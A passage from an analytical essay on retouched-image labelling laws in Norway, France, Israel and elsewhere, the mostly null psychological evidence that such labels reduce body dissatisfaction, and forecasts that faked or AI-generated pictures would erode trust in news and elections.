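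In June 2023 France passed a law on influencers, people who promote products on social media for money or other benefits. As passed, it went further than the 2016 rule. Influencers had to write "images retouchées" on promotional content not only if they had thinned or thickened a body, but also if they had changed the appearance of a face. They also had to write "images virtuelles" if AI had produced the face or body. An influencer who posted the AI-generated woman in the swimsuit example would have had to label the image, but the 2016 rule would not have required a label on a billboard. The government amended the law in November 2024 to bring it into line with EU law.

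### Norway: one pimple

Norway's parliament asked for a labelling rule in 2018, and the government responded with a bill to amend the Marketing Control Act, *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)*. Parliament passed it in June 2021 by 72 votes to 15, according to Waite's *Norway now requires influencers to declare retouched photos on Instagram* (2021).

*Reklame i sosiale medier*, from Norway's media regulator, Medietilsynet, describes a 2020 workshop at which several young Norwegians supported labels on retouched pictures. They thought that good information and clear labels might reduce the pressure somewhat. Some said their friends influenced them most, and a rule about advertising does not cover friends' personal photographs.

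Norway's labelling duty took effect on 1 July 2022. The Norwegian Consumer Authority enforces it and has published a detailed guideline. An advertisement needs a label if anyone has altered the shape, size or skin of a person's body, including the face. Even small or unflattering changes count, such as removing one pimple, tattoo or wound, or adding a freckle. Digital make-up, a fuller head of hair, a changed tooth and a slight tan also count. Because the rule covers changes made during filming as well as afterwards, it also applies to beauty filters.

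The exceptions follow from the words "shape, size or skin". An advertiser may whiten teeth or change the colour of hair and eyes without a label, but needs one to straighten teeth. Make-up, lighting and cosmetic treatment before the shoot don't require a label either. A clinic therefore needs no label for lips it has enlarged with injections, but needs one for lips it has enlarged with software, though both would look the same to a teenager.

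Applying even this strict trigger takes some judgement. Retouchers may remove yoghurt, crumbs or snot from a face without a label, because these are not natural parts of the body. But if they clean up a large area of skin, the authority may consider whether the result could cause body-image pressure. It applies a similar test to general changes in brightness or contrast, which normally need no label. Obvious parody is exempt.

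Norway's rule applies to almost every kind of commercial picture, including packaging, television commercials, billboards, video thumbnails and stock images. Foreign companies must comply if they aim an advertisement at Norwegian consumers. A Norwegian company that receives a finished campaign from abroad must work out whether the campaign needs a label. Broadcasters, publishers, agencies and board members can be liable for helping to show an unlabelled advertisement.

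Norway's label is a standard mark whose text means "Retouched person advertisement". It must cover about 7 per cent of the picture, normally in the upper left corner. In a film it must stay on screen throughout, even when the retouched person is out of shot. Influencers must say when a post is advertising whether or not the picture is retouched, and the mark also meets that requirement.

If the authority suspects that a picture is retouched, the advertiser must prove that it isn't, so the authority recommends that advertisers keep all original files. As in the British cases against L'Oréal, the authority therefore doesn't have to detect a skilful edit.

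### Three laws and two bills

| | Israel, 2013 | France, 2017 | Norway, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the label | Someone narrowed the body by graphic editing | Someone made the model's figure thinner or thicker with software | Someone changed the body's shape, size or skin, even slightly |
| Burden of proof | In a civil suit, on the person who sues; the agency must keep the originals | The advertiser must check the pictures it buys, but the article does not make it prove that a picture is unaltered | On the advertiser, once the authority suspects retouching |
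| Checker | A minister, who never appointed anyone to do it | The article names none and leaves supervision to a decree | The Norwegian Consumer Authority, with appeals to the Market Council |
| Sanction | None in the law itself | A fine of €37,500 or up to 30 per cent of advertising spending | Penalties for past breaches, or for continuing after an order to stop |

The swimsuit company would have to label the narrowed waist in all three countries, but the smoothed skin only in Norway. It could replace the sky and remove the litter bin without a label in any of them.

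Viewers can learn from a label under the Israeli or French rules that the model's figure was different in real life, but those rules don't cover most retouching of faces. Norway's rule covers much more of it, but its label shows only that someone retouched a person. Viewers can't tell whether the retoucher removed a pimple or made the model look ten kilograms lighter.

This also affects advertisers' incentives. The Norwegian rule gives a company good reason not to retouch its models at all, because even the smallest change puts a large mark on the picture. But once the company has removed a pimple, it can also narrow the waist without making the mark any bigger. Under the French rule, a company that smooths a model's skin still has a reason to leave her waist alone.

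Danish legislators used wording nearly identical to Norway's. They included a labelling duty in a 2022 bill and dropped it in 2023. A later bill, L 26 in the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, proposed the duty again from July 2025. It would require businesses to label advertising pictures and films altered in a way that changes a person's body shape, size or skin. Danish law had no such rule at the time and relied on general duties of good marketing practice.

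In Britain, Luke Evans, a Conservative MP and a doctor, introduced a Digitally Altered Body Images Bill in 2020 and again in 2022. It would have made advertisers, broadcasters and publishers display a logo when someone had digitally altered the proportions of a body or body part. This is closer to the French rule than the Norwegian one, since smoothing skin does not change proportions. The bill did not become law.

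CAP and its broadcast counterpart BCAP, the committees that write the British advertising codes, meanwhile ran their own review and called for evidence in 2021. Their *Body image in advertising* includes questions about the techniques advertisers use to alter pictures digitally and how these can change body parts. The review dealt with the harm that Jo Swinson had raised in 2011 and that the regulator's rulings had not addressed.

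### Enforcement in Norway

Seven months after the Norwegian rule took effect, some brands had begun to use the mark, but it did not appear on influencers' feeds, according to *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* (Zubi, 2023), a comment piece for the trade site CORQ. The authority was investigating complaints but had not fined anyone.

In May 2023 the authority, Forbrukertilsynet (2023), included the duty to label altered bodies in a much broader warning to a clinic about TikTok posts by the clinic and its staff. The letter also covered the rules on marketing that children can see and on identifying advertising in social media. The authority enclosed screenshots of unlawful posts and warned that the list was incomplete.

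In just over three years under the rule, the authority carried out two inspections and imposed no penalties. It maintains that the rule has a preventive effect.

The supervision chapter of Forbrukertilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, describes work on body-image pressure but doesn't mention the retouching label. In April 2025 the authority warned three cosmetic clinics that it would ban their social media advertising, with penalties if they continued, because the posts could put such pressure on children. The clinics deleted the posts or hid them from children, and the authority closed the cases without a formal decision. It acted under the rules on marketing to children, which can apply to an advertisement whether or not it is retouched. In July 2025 it gained the power to fine companies for past breaches of this kind.

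The clinics' quick retreat suggests that a credible threat can work. Advertisers who omit the retouching mark have had less to fear. In 2025 the authority received 6,429 tips from the public on every kind of consumer problem, took up 170 cases with businesses, and announced or imposed penalties 11 times. Of the tips about marketing to children, 111 concerned social media posts that were poorly labelled as advertisements or not labelled at all.

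The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2026), a separate body that represents consumers, told the government that companies could break consumer law almost without risk. It cited a count by the business news site E24, which showed that the authority had fined companies in only 14 of the 664 cases where it found breaches from 2018 to 2021, about 2 per cent. The council's own tally for 2023 to 2025 found three fines for past breaches and 26 orders that carried a penalty only if the company disobeyed, which three companies did. After appeals, the total payable for the three years was about 3.6 million kroner, with one fine of 2 million still under appeal.

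These figures cover everything the authority supervises, from electricity contracts to invoice fees, so they don't directly measure compliance with the label rule. But they help explain why a company might ignore it. The authority says the Market Council requires it to give each business individual guidance before imposing a sanction, however serious the breach. An influencer could therefore leave the label off without being sanctioned until the authority wrote to her personally.

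Guidance on one type of breach may not count towards a fine for another. In 2023 the authority found, for the third time in four years, that the kitchenware chain Kitch'n had broken the law in its Black Week sales. It did not fine the chain, explaining that this was a different type of breach, which it had not raised with the company before. By that reasoning, an advertiser already warned about hidden advertising might be entitled to another warning for failing to label a photograph in which a waist had been slimmed.

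The Norwegian government has proposed clarifying in law that the authority can impose sanctions without negotiating first. The authority would still have a general duty to give guidance, but it could penalise a clear breach where it thought this necessary. For now, the stated penalties make the law look considerably stronger than it has been in practice.

### Less retouching or an ignored law

Zubi asked whether the marks were missing because influencers were editing less or because they had become more discreet. The same question remained open about the missing Israeli notices. She suggested that influencers may leave the mark off partly because it takes up 7 per cent of the picture and draws attention away from the product a brand is paying to promote.

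A sample of advertisements would help to settle the question if it included the original pictures. If the authority picked 400 advertisements showing people and found the mark on 15, it would then ask all 400 advertisers for their original files. If 20 pictures turned out to be altered, most advertisers required to use the mark would have done so, and marks would be rare because retouching was rare. If 200 were altered, nearly all the advertisers required to use the mark would have left it off. Counting only the marks, as the Israeli students did, would give 15 in both cases.

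Norway is better placed than Israel or France to count unlabelled retouched advertisements, because an advertiser suspected of retouching has to prove that it did not. Some cases would still be difficult, since an influencer who films through a beauty filter may have no unfiltered recording to hand over. Even a file that has not been edited since the app saved it could show a changed face.

The count would also not show whether the law had made retouching rarer. Testing the authority's claim of a preventive effect would require a comparison with campaigns from before July 2022, if advertisers still have those files. Researchers could also compare the versions of a photograph that a company publishes in Norway and Denmark, which would not require the originals. If the model has pimples only in the Norwegian version, the Norwegian rule is a likely reason. If the versions match, the company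 may have ignored the rule or followed it in both countries.

The best indirect evidence of compliance comes from a simpler duty, to disclose that a post is an advertisement. In the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely* (2024), authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers. They found that 97 per cent posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. A short notice is much easier to add than the Norwegian mark, so influencers who omit the notice are unlikely to add the mark voluntarily.

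Influencers, then, more likely ignored the law than stopped retouching. There is less evidence that large companies ignored it. They have lawyers and standard procedures, some had adopted the mark by early 2023, and a company that dislikes the mark can publish the unretouched picture instead. The Norwegian rule may well have led some of them to stop retouching, but neither the authority's fines nor the number of marks would show this.

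### People whom nobody photographed

The Norwegian guideline defines retouching as changes that someone makes while a picture is being taken or afterward. The authority considers AI-generated people to fall outside the labelling duty, as the generated woman in the swimsuit example did under the label law.

The swimsuit company must cover 7 per cent of its poster with a mark if it photographs a woman and removes one pimple, but it needs no mark if it generates a woman with perfect skin and an impossible waist. The rule was meant to reduce the number of idealised bodies in advertising, but here it gives advertisers a reason to choose the more idealised body. Legislators had little reason to foresee this when they voted in June 2021, because image generators were not yet in general use.

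AI editing of a real person's photograph still counts as retouching. In the trade publication Kom24, Meri Wiik wrote that AI had enlarged her breasts in a picture without her asking, and she questioned AI models that follow a skewed ideal of beauty. A company that used such a picture in an advertisement would have to label it, even if the software made the change unprompted, because the edit changed the size of a real woman's body.

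A digital double of a real model is harder to classify. With her consent, a company might build one from photographs of her and show it in a new swimsuit on a beach she has never visited. If the double is slimmer than she is, the image alters a real person's body, but the guideline's definition assumes that someone photographed the scene, and nobody did.

Norwegians have begun to argue for a broader label. In August 2026 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported a researcher's complaint that AI-generated pictures were littering the Fish Market in Bergen, along with the Consumer Council's call for labels on generated pictures (Blom (2026), *Mener «KI-søppel» har overtatt Fisketorget i Bergen*). Wiik has argued in Kom24 that people have a right to know what they are consuming. That reason has little to do with body image, and it would justify labelling generated pictures of food as much as generated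 pictures of people.

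## What labels on retouched pictures do to viewers

Even if every advertiser in Israel, France and Norway obeyed the law, the labels would protect viewers only if they changed how people felt about their own bodies. Psychologists have tested this, and most experiments have found no benefit.

The sponsors of these laws predicted that pictures of idealised bodies would make people unhappier with their own, and that a label would prevent this. There is considerably better evidence that the pictures do harm than that labels prevent it.

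### How much harm the pictures do

Marika Tiggemann, a psychologist at Flinders University in South Australia, has run many of the experiments, and most follow the same plan. For *Warning: This image has been digitally altered* (2017), she, Zoe Brown and two colleagues gave 320 female students a folder designed to look like a fashion magazine, supposedly to test how effective its fashion spreads were. Each student looked at 14 spreads for 45 seconds each. Before and after, the students marked on a 100-millimetre line how dissatisfied they felt at that moment with their weight and appearance. One group saw only products such as shoes and handbags. The other students saw mainly thin models, and finished about 3.5 points out of 100 more dissatisfied than that group.

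Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2016), in *Does timing of digital alteration information matter?*, showed 280 students advertisements with thin models. The pictures raised the students' average dissatisfaction from about 47 to 49 points. This was a small increase, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the students' scores, which was about 25 points.

The 2017 paper cites four reviews that found a reliable harm across many such studies, especially among women who already worried about their bodies. It also cites a dissenting review by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who argued that thin ideals affect some viewers but not most. These positions are fairly close, because a serious effect on a vulnerable minority could still produce a small average effect.

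Most of these experiments compare pictures of models with pictures of handbags, so they don't show what slimming a model adds. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* tests this more directly. The researchers altered copies of photographs of normal-weight women to make them look underweight or overweight. They had 90 young women do a 15-minute memory task with one of the three sets, then repeated the experiment with 96 women who were already unhappy with their bodies. In both experiments, women who had seen the normal or heavier bodies were more satisfied with their own size afterwards than women who had seen the underweight ones. The pictures did not affect how much chocolate the women ate that day.

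The sponsors of Israel's law feared eating disorders, which are very different from the dissatisfaction viewers report by marking a line. *Interventions That Use Highly Visual Social Media Platforms* (Copez-Lonzoy, Bazalar-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) reports that body dissatisfaction predicts the onset of eating disorders, and that 20 to 40 per cent of adolescent girls are severely dissatisfied with their bodies. The highest Israeli estimate for eating disorders was 8 per cent of girls and young women, so most who are unhappy with their bodies do not become ill. Researchers cannot randomly assign girls to ten years of fashion advertising to find out how much it contributes. The effects of seeing many pictures might add up, or viewers might get used to the pictures.

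Surveys cover longer periods than experiments but don't show which way the cause runs. *Don’t feel comfortable in your own skin* (2025) pooled 18 studies with 24,384 participants and found that heavier users of social media were more dissatisfied with their bodies. Social media may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may spend more time looking at other people's pictures. The first forecast was partly right, because pictures of thin models make many women feel slightly worse straight away. They may also cause illness, but these experiments can't establish that.

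### Why a label should help

The case for labels rests on the theory of social comparison. The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1954 that people judge themselves by comparing themselves with others. In this account, a woman who sees a model compares herself with the model, falls short and feels worse. If a label tells her that someone slimmed the model's waist with software, she should realise that the waist is not a fair standard, stop comparing and keep her opinion of herself.

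Researchers can measure each step of a label's effect by asking women how realistic the models looked, how much they compared themselves with the models, and how they felt afterwards.

The first published result was encouraging. In *Reality check*, Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012) showed each of 102 women students fashion spreads with either no label, a generic label marking the image as digitally altered, or a specific label describing how it had been altered. Women in both label groups were less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw no label, although their mood was no better. The paper appeared in February 2012, a month before the Knesset passed its law. Adatto's bill had been in progress since 2010, so Israel's legislators designed their notice before anyone had published evidence that one could work.

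### Later results

The same laboratory soon failed to replicate the benefit. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues, 2013) reported two experiments, with 120 and 114 students, that used advertisements instead of fashion spreads. Neither a generic nor a specific label reduced body dissatisfaction.

Researchers elsewhere also found no benefit from labels. *Effects of exposure to thin-ideal media images on body dissatisfaction* (Ata, Thompson and Small, 2013) tested two notices on 342 American students. One, worded much like the French label, described the picture as a "Retouched photograph aimed at changing a person's physical appearance". The other warned that trying to look as thin as the model might be dangerous. Ata's thesis, *Does Inclusion of a Disclaimer versus Warning Reduce the Effects of Exposure* (2012), gives the result for 283 women.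 Those who saw either notice were no less dissatisfied with their bodies than those who saw the advertisements without a notice. Only the women who saw car advertisements instead were less dissatisfied.

*Reducing the negative effects of media exposure on body image* (2016), the largest test, used pictures of swimsuit models. David Frederick and his colleagues at Chapman University in California recruited 1,268 women for one study and 820 for another. Some women saw the pictures with a red warning that they had been photoshopped. Others saw them with mocking comments added by the researchers, such as a thought bubble saying that a model had last eaten a cheeseburger five years earlier. Neither the warnings nor the comments made women more satisfied with their bodies. The average participant was 35, according to Medical Xpress' *Team publishes research on use of disclaimer labels to combat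 negative effects* (2016), so the lack of benefit is not confined to students.

By then the 2012 result looked odd, and one possible explanation was the type of picture. Readers may already expect advertisements to be fake, but learn something from a label on a fashion spread. Tiggemann's 2017 experiment tested this by using fashion spreads again. It also tested three sizes of label, the largest covering 7 per cent of the page, as Israeli law requires. The averages below adjust for how dissatisfied the women were to begin with.

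| What the women saw | Body dissatisfaction afterwards (0 to 100) | How realistic the models seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Products only | 46.5 | not asked |
| Thin models, no label | 50.1 | 3.0 |
| Thin models, small label | 48.8 | 3.1 |
| Thin models, large label | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Thin models, label of 7 per cent | 49.9 | 2.9 |

None of the differences between the label groups was statistically significant. But with only 64 women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The margin of error around the labels' average effect was about 3.3 points in either direction, almost as large as the harm the labels were supposed to prevent.

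Adding two more experiments from the same laboratory narrows the range. These are the study of 280 students and Bury, Tiggemann and Slater's *The effect of digital alteration disclaimer labels on social comparison* (2016), which had 378 participants. All three experiments used the same scale and almost the same generic wording. Pooling their published averages, with more weight for the more precise results, puts women who saw the generic label about 1 point more dissatisfied than women who saw none. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 points better to 3 points worse. This allows only a very slight average benefit for Australian students looking at magazine pictures for about eleven minutes.

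### Where the theory breaks

The labels may have failed partly because they added little to what women already believed. In the table, women rated the models at about 3 out of 7 for realism whether or not they saw a label.

A label might fail even if it convinced viewers that a picture was unrealistic. In the experiment with 280 students, how dissatisfied a woman felt afterwards had almost no relation to how realistic she found the models (a correlation of 0.03), but it was clearly related to how much she had compared herself with them (0.43). Jennifer Mills, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, gave one possible reason in the university's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019): "People tend to want what they cannot have."

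In the experiment with 378 students, the labels failed even when women only had to look at the advertisements. Defenders of the theory could otherwise argue that people compare themselves automatically and correct the comparison only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. In most experiments, participants had to rate each advertisement for things like creativity, which may have kept them too busy. The labels also failed for students who rated the advertisements as usual and for those who answered questions that nudged them to compare, such as whether they would like their body to look like the model's.

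The instructions, however, mattered a good deal. Average dissatisfaction was 48.4 among women rating the layout and creativity, and 55.8 among women nudged to compare. This 7-point gap is larger than the effect of the pictures in the 2017 experiment. Labels only give viewers information about a picture, which seems to matter less than what they do with the picture.

Labels may come too late, after viewers have compared themselves with the model. The 280 students therefore read a message before they opened the folder. Half read that nearly all fashion advertisements are airbrushed, and the rest read about types of magazine. The warning made no difference to how they felt, whether or not the pictures had labels. *Can Disclaimer Labels or Dove Evolution Commercial Mitigate Negative Effects* (2019) reports a test of a more vivid warning, a film by the soap brand Dove that shows a model being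 made up and retouched for a billboard. Neither the film nor the labels prevented a drop in body satisfaction among 287 women, although the women understood the purpose of both. A follow-up two weeks later found no delayed benefit.

Longer warnings may even do harm. In Tiggemann, Brown and Anderberg (2019), *Effect of digital alteration information and disclaimer labels*, 363 students read a news story before they saw the advertisements. Those who read about digital alteration ended up more dissatisfied than those who read about magazine circulation. This counts against the argument that Israel's law did good by getting people to talk about retouched pictures. Years of discussion may change attitudes in ways that one news story cannot, but the only measured effect was harmful.

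### Labels that make things worse

Specific labels are the most troublesome. In the 2013 experiments, they increased dissatisfaction among women who habitually compare their looks with other people's. The same effect appeared in the 378-student experiment, but only among women who were rating the advertisements' layout and creativity. In that condition, specific labels made habitual comparers feel worse and women who rarely compare themselves feel better, so the effects partly cancelled out in the average. The harm depends on the circumstances, and in 2012 specific labels had helped.

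Eye-tracking studies suggest how labels might increase body dissatisfaction. *Directing gaze* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2014) recorded where 60 women looked in four advertisements. The women read the labels, and those that named the altered body parts changed where they looked next, especially among women who habitually compare their appearance with others'. These labels did not change the total time the women spent looking at particular parts of the body. *Impact on visual attention and relationship with body dissatisfaction* (2016), a study of 120 women by the same researchers, found that such labels drew the eye to the parts they named and that this increased dissatisfaction.

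The experiments suggest that a label saying what the retoucher changed would be riskier than a generic one for the women legislators most want to protect. Adding that detail would otherwise be the obvious way to improve Norway's mark, which is generic, as is the French label. An Israeli notice, which has to disclose that someone narrowed the body, is closer to the specific kind.

Warnings about health or feelings have also had unwanted effects. Tiggemann and Brown (2018), in *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements*, showed 340 students advertisements with one of four labels or none. No label reduced dissatisfaction. One label warned that the pictures might make women feel bad about themselves, and another said that the model was underweight. Both made women compare themselves more and find the models more realistic. It makes sense that the underweight label had this second effect, since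 a statement about a model's weight implies that her thin body is real.

Kwan, Haynos and colleagues (2018), in *Warning labels on fashion images*, studied behaviour as well as feelings. They showed 118 students fashion images with or without a warning label and then offered them snacks. The labels made no difference overall. But students who already restricted their eating consumed 170 kilocalories on average after seeing labelled pictures and 286 after seeing unlabelled ones. Eating less is worrying in people at risk of an eating disorder, but the finding comes from a subgroup of a small sample and needs repeating.

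The same researchers had participants look at new pictures once a week for four weeks, because a label might work only after people have seen it many times. The repeated labels gave no protection and made women pay more attention to appearance. Only 64 of the 118 students completed the follow-up, and four weeks is much shorter than the years a national law would be in force.

### The reviews

*A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* (McComb and Mills, 2020) found 15 experiments published up to February 2019 and concluded that labels did not reduce women's body dissatisfaction or improve their mood. According to York University, 11 of the experiments found no effect on body dissatisfaction, three found a medium-sized benefit and one found a small to medium harm.

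A tally like this counts small experiments the same as large ones, though a small one may have too few participants to detect a real effect. If labels never worked, we would expect fewer than one of the 15 experiments to show a statistically significant benefit by chance, yet three did. Either labels help under conditions nobody has identified, or journals were more willing to publish successes. Danthinne and colleagues (2020) also began a second review that pooled the research, *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image*, by noting that the findings diverged. Still, the largest experiment and the attempt to repeat the first success deserve the most weight, and both found no benefit.

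### People and pictures the experiments mostly missed

Legislators were thinking of teenage girls, but most of the participants were university students aged about 20. McComb and Mills called for research on adolescents and men. The main hint that younger viewers may respond differently comes from Veldhuis and colleagues (2014), in *Counteracting Media's Thin-Body Ideal for Adolescent Girls*. They tested labels about the models' weight and found that plain information countered negative body perceptions better than warnings did. Their labels were not about retouching, however, and a similar notice backfired with Tiggemann and Brown's students. The Israeli and French laws may therefore work better on fourteen-year-olds than on the women in the laboratory, but their sponsors had no evidence that they would.

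The experiments also provide little evidence about Norway's rule on skin, because the standard scale covers weight and general appearance, not faces specifically. In a British trial of 132 Instagram users, reviewed by Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues, those who looked at idealised pictures such as attractive smiles for five minutes became less satisfied with their own faces than those who saw neutral pictures. This supports Norway's view that faces matter, but it isn't evidence that labels help.

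A label could in principle be more useful on social media than on an advertisement, because viewers are less likely to know that the picture is false. A classmate's filtered selfie looks much more like a record of a real face than an advertisement in *Vogue* does. MacCallum and Widdows describe an experiment in which more than half of the participants failed to notice airbrushing such as whitened teeth and removed wrinkles. People who believed retouching was common were no better at spotting it.

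Studies of disclaimers on social media pictures have had mixed results. Fardouly and Holland, in *Social media is not real life*, showed idealised social media pictures to 164 American women aged 18 to 25 and found that the pictures harmed body image with or without disclaimer comments. Livingston, Holland and Fardouly (2020), in *Exposing digital posing*, tested captions in which the woman in the picture admitted that it was unrealistic. Viewers did not find the pictures less realistic, compare themselves less or feel better, and they judged the woman less warm. But PsyPost's *Study suggests reality check comments on Instagram images can help* reports an experiment by Tiggemann in which comments calling the pictures unattainable protected viewers. These comments may have helped because they show that other people reject the ideal, which a label reporting an edit does not.

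The experiments described here used retouched pictures of real women. Viewers who saw a label on an AI-generated picture would learn that the woman does not exist. If the theory behind the labels were right, this should prevent comparison more effectively than a notice about a slimmed waist. But women already rated the models as unrealistic and compared themselves with them anyway, so learning that a model does not exist may well change little.

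### Labels as a deterrent

The Norwegian Consumer Authority claims that its rule has a preventive effect. On this view, the label is a penalty that companies avoid by not retouching the model's body, and viewers benefit from seeing bodies that have not been retouched. This effect does not depend on the label reassuring viewers.

The laboratory experiments cannot refute the argument that labels deter retouching, because they compare labelled and unlabelled copies of the same picture, while a deterrent changes which pictures companies publish. The argument does require that advertisers retouch less to avoid the label, and that the pictures they publish instead harm viewers less.

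Whether advertisers dislike the label enough to change their pictures depends as much on shoppers as on companies. Researchers could show people the same swimsuit poster with and without the label and ask whether they would buy the swimsuit. Viewers thought less of women who put disclaimers on their own pictures, which suggests that people are judged for admitting to artifice, but a company that admits to it may not lose sales. If shoppers don't care, the label only inconveniences designers, and the threat of a fine, which has been slight in Norway, has to persuade advertisers to change.

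The second requirement has some support, since the women in the memory-task experiments were more satisfied after seeing bodies of normal size than after seeing slimmed copies. But instead of replacing a slimmed model with an ordinary one, a company can hire somebody thinner. Tiggemann, Slater and Smyth (2014), in *'Retouch free'*, showed 224 students fashion shoots with thin models, either with no label or with a label stating that the pictures had not been digitally altered. Dissatisfaction rose after the students saw the pictures, and the label made no difference. A law that eliminated retouching but left the thin models in place might therefore achieve very little. Israel's weight certificates addressed this problem in principle, but Norway has no equivalent.

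There may be more direct ways than labels to change the pictures people see. In another trial that Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues reviewed, with 159 young Australians, some participants joined private Facebook groups while a control group received no posts. Posts celebrating a variety of bodies, three times a day for two weeks, slightly reduced body dissatisfaction. The review covered eight trials with 4,975 participants and found modest benefits, which is still more than most experiments with labels have shown.

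The best test of deterrence would extend the comparison of Norwegian and Danish advertisements to viewers. Researchers could remove the labels and show teenagers the same brands' pictures from both countries, from before and after the Norwegian rule took effect. If the Norwegian pictures had become less harmful to the teenagers than the Danish ones, the law would have worked even if the labels comforted no one.

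## Forecasts that faked pictures would ruin trust and sway elections

The labelling laws rest on a forecast about how pictures make people feel. According to a much older forecast about what people believe, once photographs become easy to fake, the public will stop trusting real ones, or will trust the fakes and vote accordingly. The evidence on this older forecast comes from surveys, election counts and some small experiments.

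### Warnings since 1869

In the 1860s the American photographer William Mumler exposed plates more than once to make portraits in which a ghost seemed to stand behind the sitter, and sold them. After his trial, the *New York World* asked in May 1869 who could still trust a photograph, and predicted ruined reputations and confused historians. The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023) quoted the column in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* because it reads so much like 2018 journalism about deepfakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that a 1912 American bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it did not pass the Senate.

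Digital editing prompted more warnings. *National Geographic* digitally moved a pyramid in a photograph in 1982. Three years later, *Whole Earth Review* put a faked photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of *The New York Times Magazine*, warned in *In Our Own Image* (1990) that photography could lose its credibility. William J. Mitchell, an architect and computing scholar, argued in *The Reconfigured Eye* (1992) that digital images were displacing photography much as photography had displaced painting.

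Campbell recorded that in 1994, the year *Time* darkened O.J. Simpson's face, a committee at New York University proposed an icon to tell readers which pictures came from a camera and which from a computer. Campbell also quoted the photographer Philip Jones Griffiths, who said in 1999 that his was probably "the last generation that will accept the integrity of the photograph".

In 2018 the journalist Franklin Foer predicted in *The Atlantic* that deepfake videos would destroy people's faith in a common reality. At about the same time, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron made more specific forecasts. They wrote that a well-timed fake could tip an election, and that a guilty person could more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a harm they called the liar's dividend. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most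 severe short-term risk. By March 2026, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about that year's midterm elections, according to a Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

Most of the earlier warnings are hard to check because they give neither a date nor a measure. George Wedding's had a deadline, but when it passed in the early 1990s, people still used photographs as records of fact. If Griffiths had been right, jurors in their twenties would now give little weight to photographic evidence. In 2021 a Minneapolis jury convicted a police officer of murdering George Floyd in a case that prosecutors built around a teenager's phone video. One trial proves little about a whole public, but this one is hard to imagine if people had stopped accepting photographs as records of fact.

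### Trust in the news

Surveys of trust in the news seem to support the pessimists. Since 1972, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share who said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust was 72 per cent in 1976, 53 per cent in 1997, 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025.

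Gallup's figures don't show that editing software caused this fall in trust. Gallup didn't ask the question between 1976 and 1997, so we can't tell from its figures whether the fall began before or after Photoshop went on sale in 1990. The question is also about reporting in general, so someone who answers "not very much" may be thinking of a newspaper's politics rather than its photographs.

Comparing who lost trust gives better evidence of whether faked pictures caused the loss. In 2016 Gallup found that 51 per cent of Democrats trusted the media but only 14 per cent of Republicans did, although both groups had been seeing the same retouched pictures for years. Countries differ just as much. In a 2025 survey for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, about two-thirds of Finns trusted most news most of the time, compared with less than a quarter of Greeks, although Photoshop is available in both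 countries. The average across all 48 countries surveyed was 40 per cent, the same as in 2023 and 2024, while image generators were spreading quickly.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, blame distrust of the media on political polarisation and the collapse of newspapers' income. These explanations fit the party gap in trust better than photo editing does. Faked pictures could still have made a small contribution, which a national survey could not detect.

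In a 2020 experiment, the political communication scholars Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The videos deceived relatively few of them but left many unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This is the harm Foer feared, but on a much smaller scale, since it followed a single viewing and affected trust in a source that people were already suspicious of.

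The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. People who have heard for years that nothing on a screen can be believed might start to act on that, even if they see few fakes.

### Can people tell?

People are poor at spotting altered photographs. In an experiment that MacCallum and Widdows describe, most people missed the airbrushing, and many who noticed something could not say what had changed.

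People do no better with AI-generated pictures. In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the forensics expert Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from generated ones. They were right 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and another group rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies of people judging synthetic media and found an average accuracy of about 55 per cent, with a margin of error that included chance. In 2025 Microsoft reported that some 12,500 people taking an online quiz made 287,000 judgments about pictures and got 62 per cent right.

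Those participants looked at output from generators that have since been replaced, so people are unlikely to be doing better now. Ordinary chatbots offer little help. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular ones between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

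An accuracy of 62 per cent is worse than it sounds. If 5 of every 100 pictures in somebody's feed are fake, and she judges real and fake pictures equally well, she will catch about three of the fakes but also reject about 36 genuine photographs. Telling her to be more suspicious would make her reject far more additional genuine pictures than fakes.

These studies measure whether people can classify a picture with nothing else to go on, but a picture usually comes with a sender, a caption and a place in an argument. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argued that whether people believe a fake does not depend only on its technical quality. Viewers may reject a flawless fake from a stranger and accept a clumsy one that flatters their side.

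### The 2024 elections

Six weeks before the 2024 vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. Kapoor and Narayanan checked what had happened by going through *WIRED* magazine's 78-entry list of AI use in elections around the world that year.

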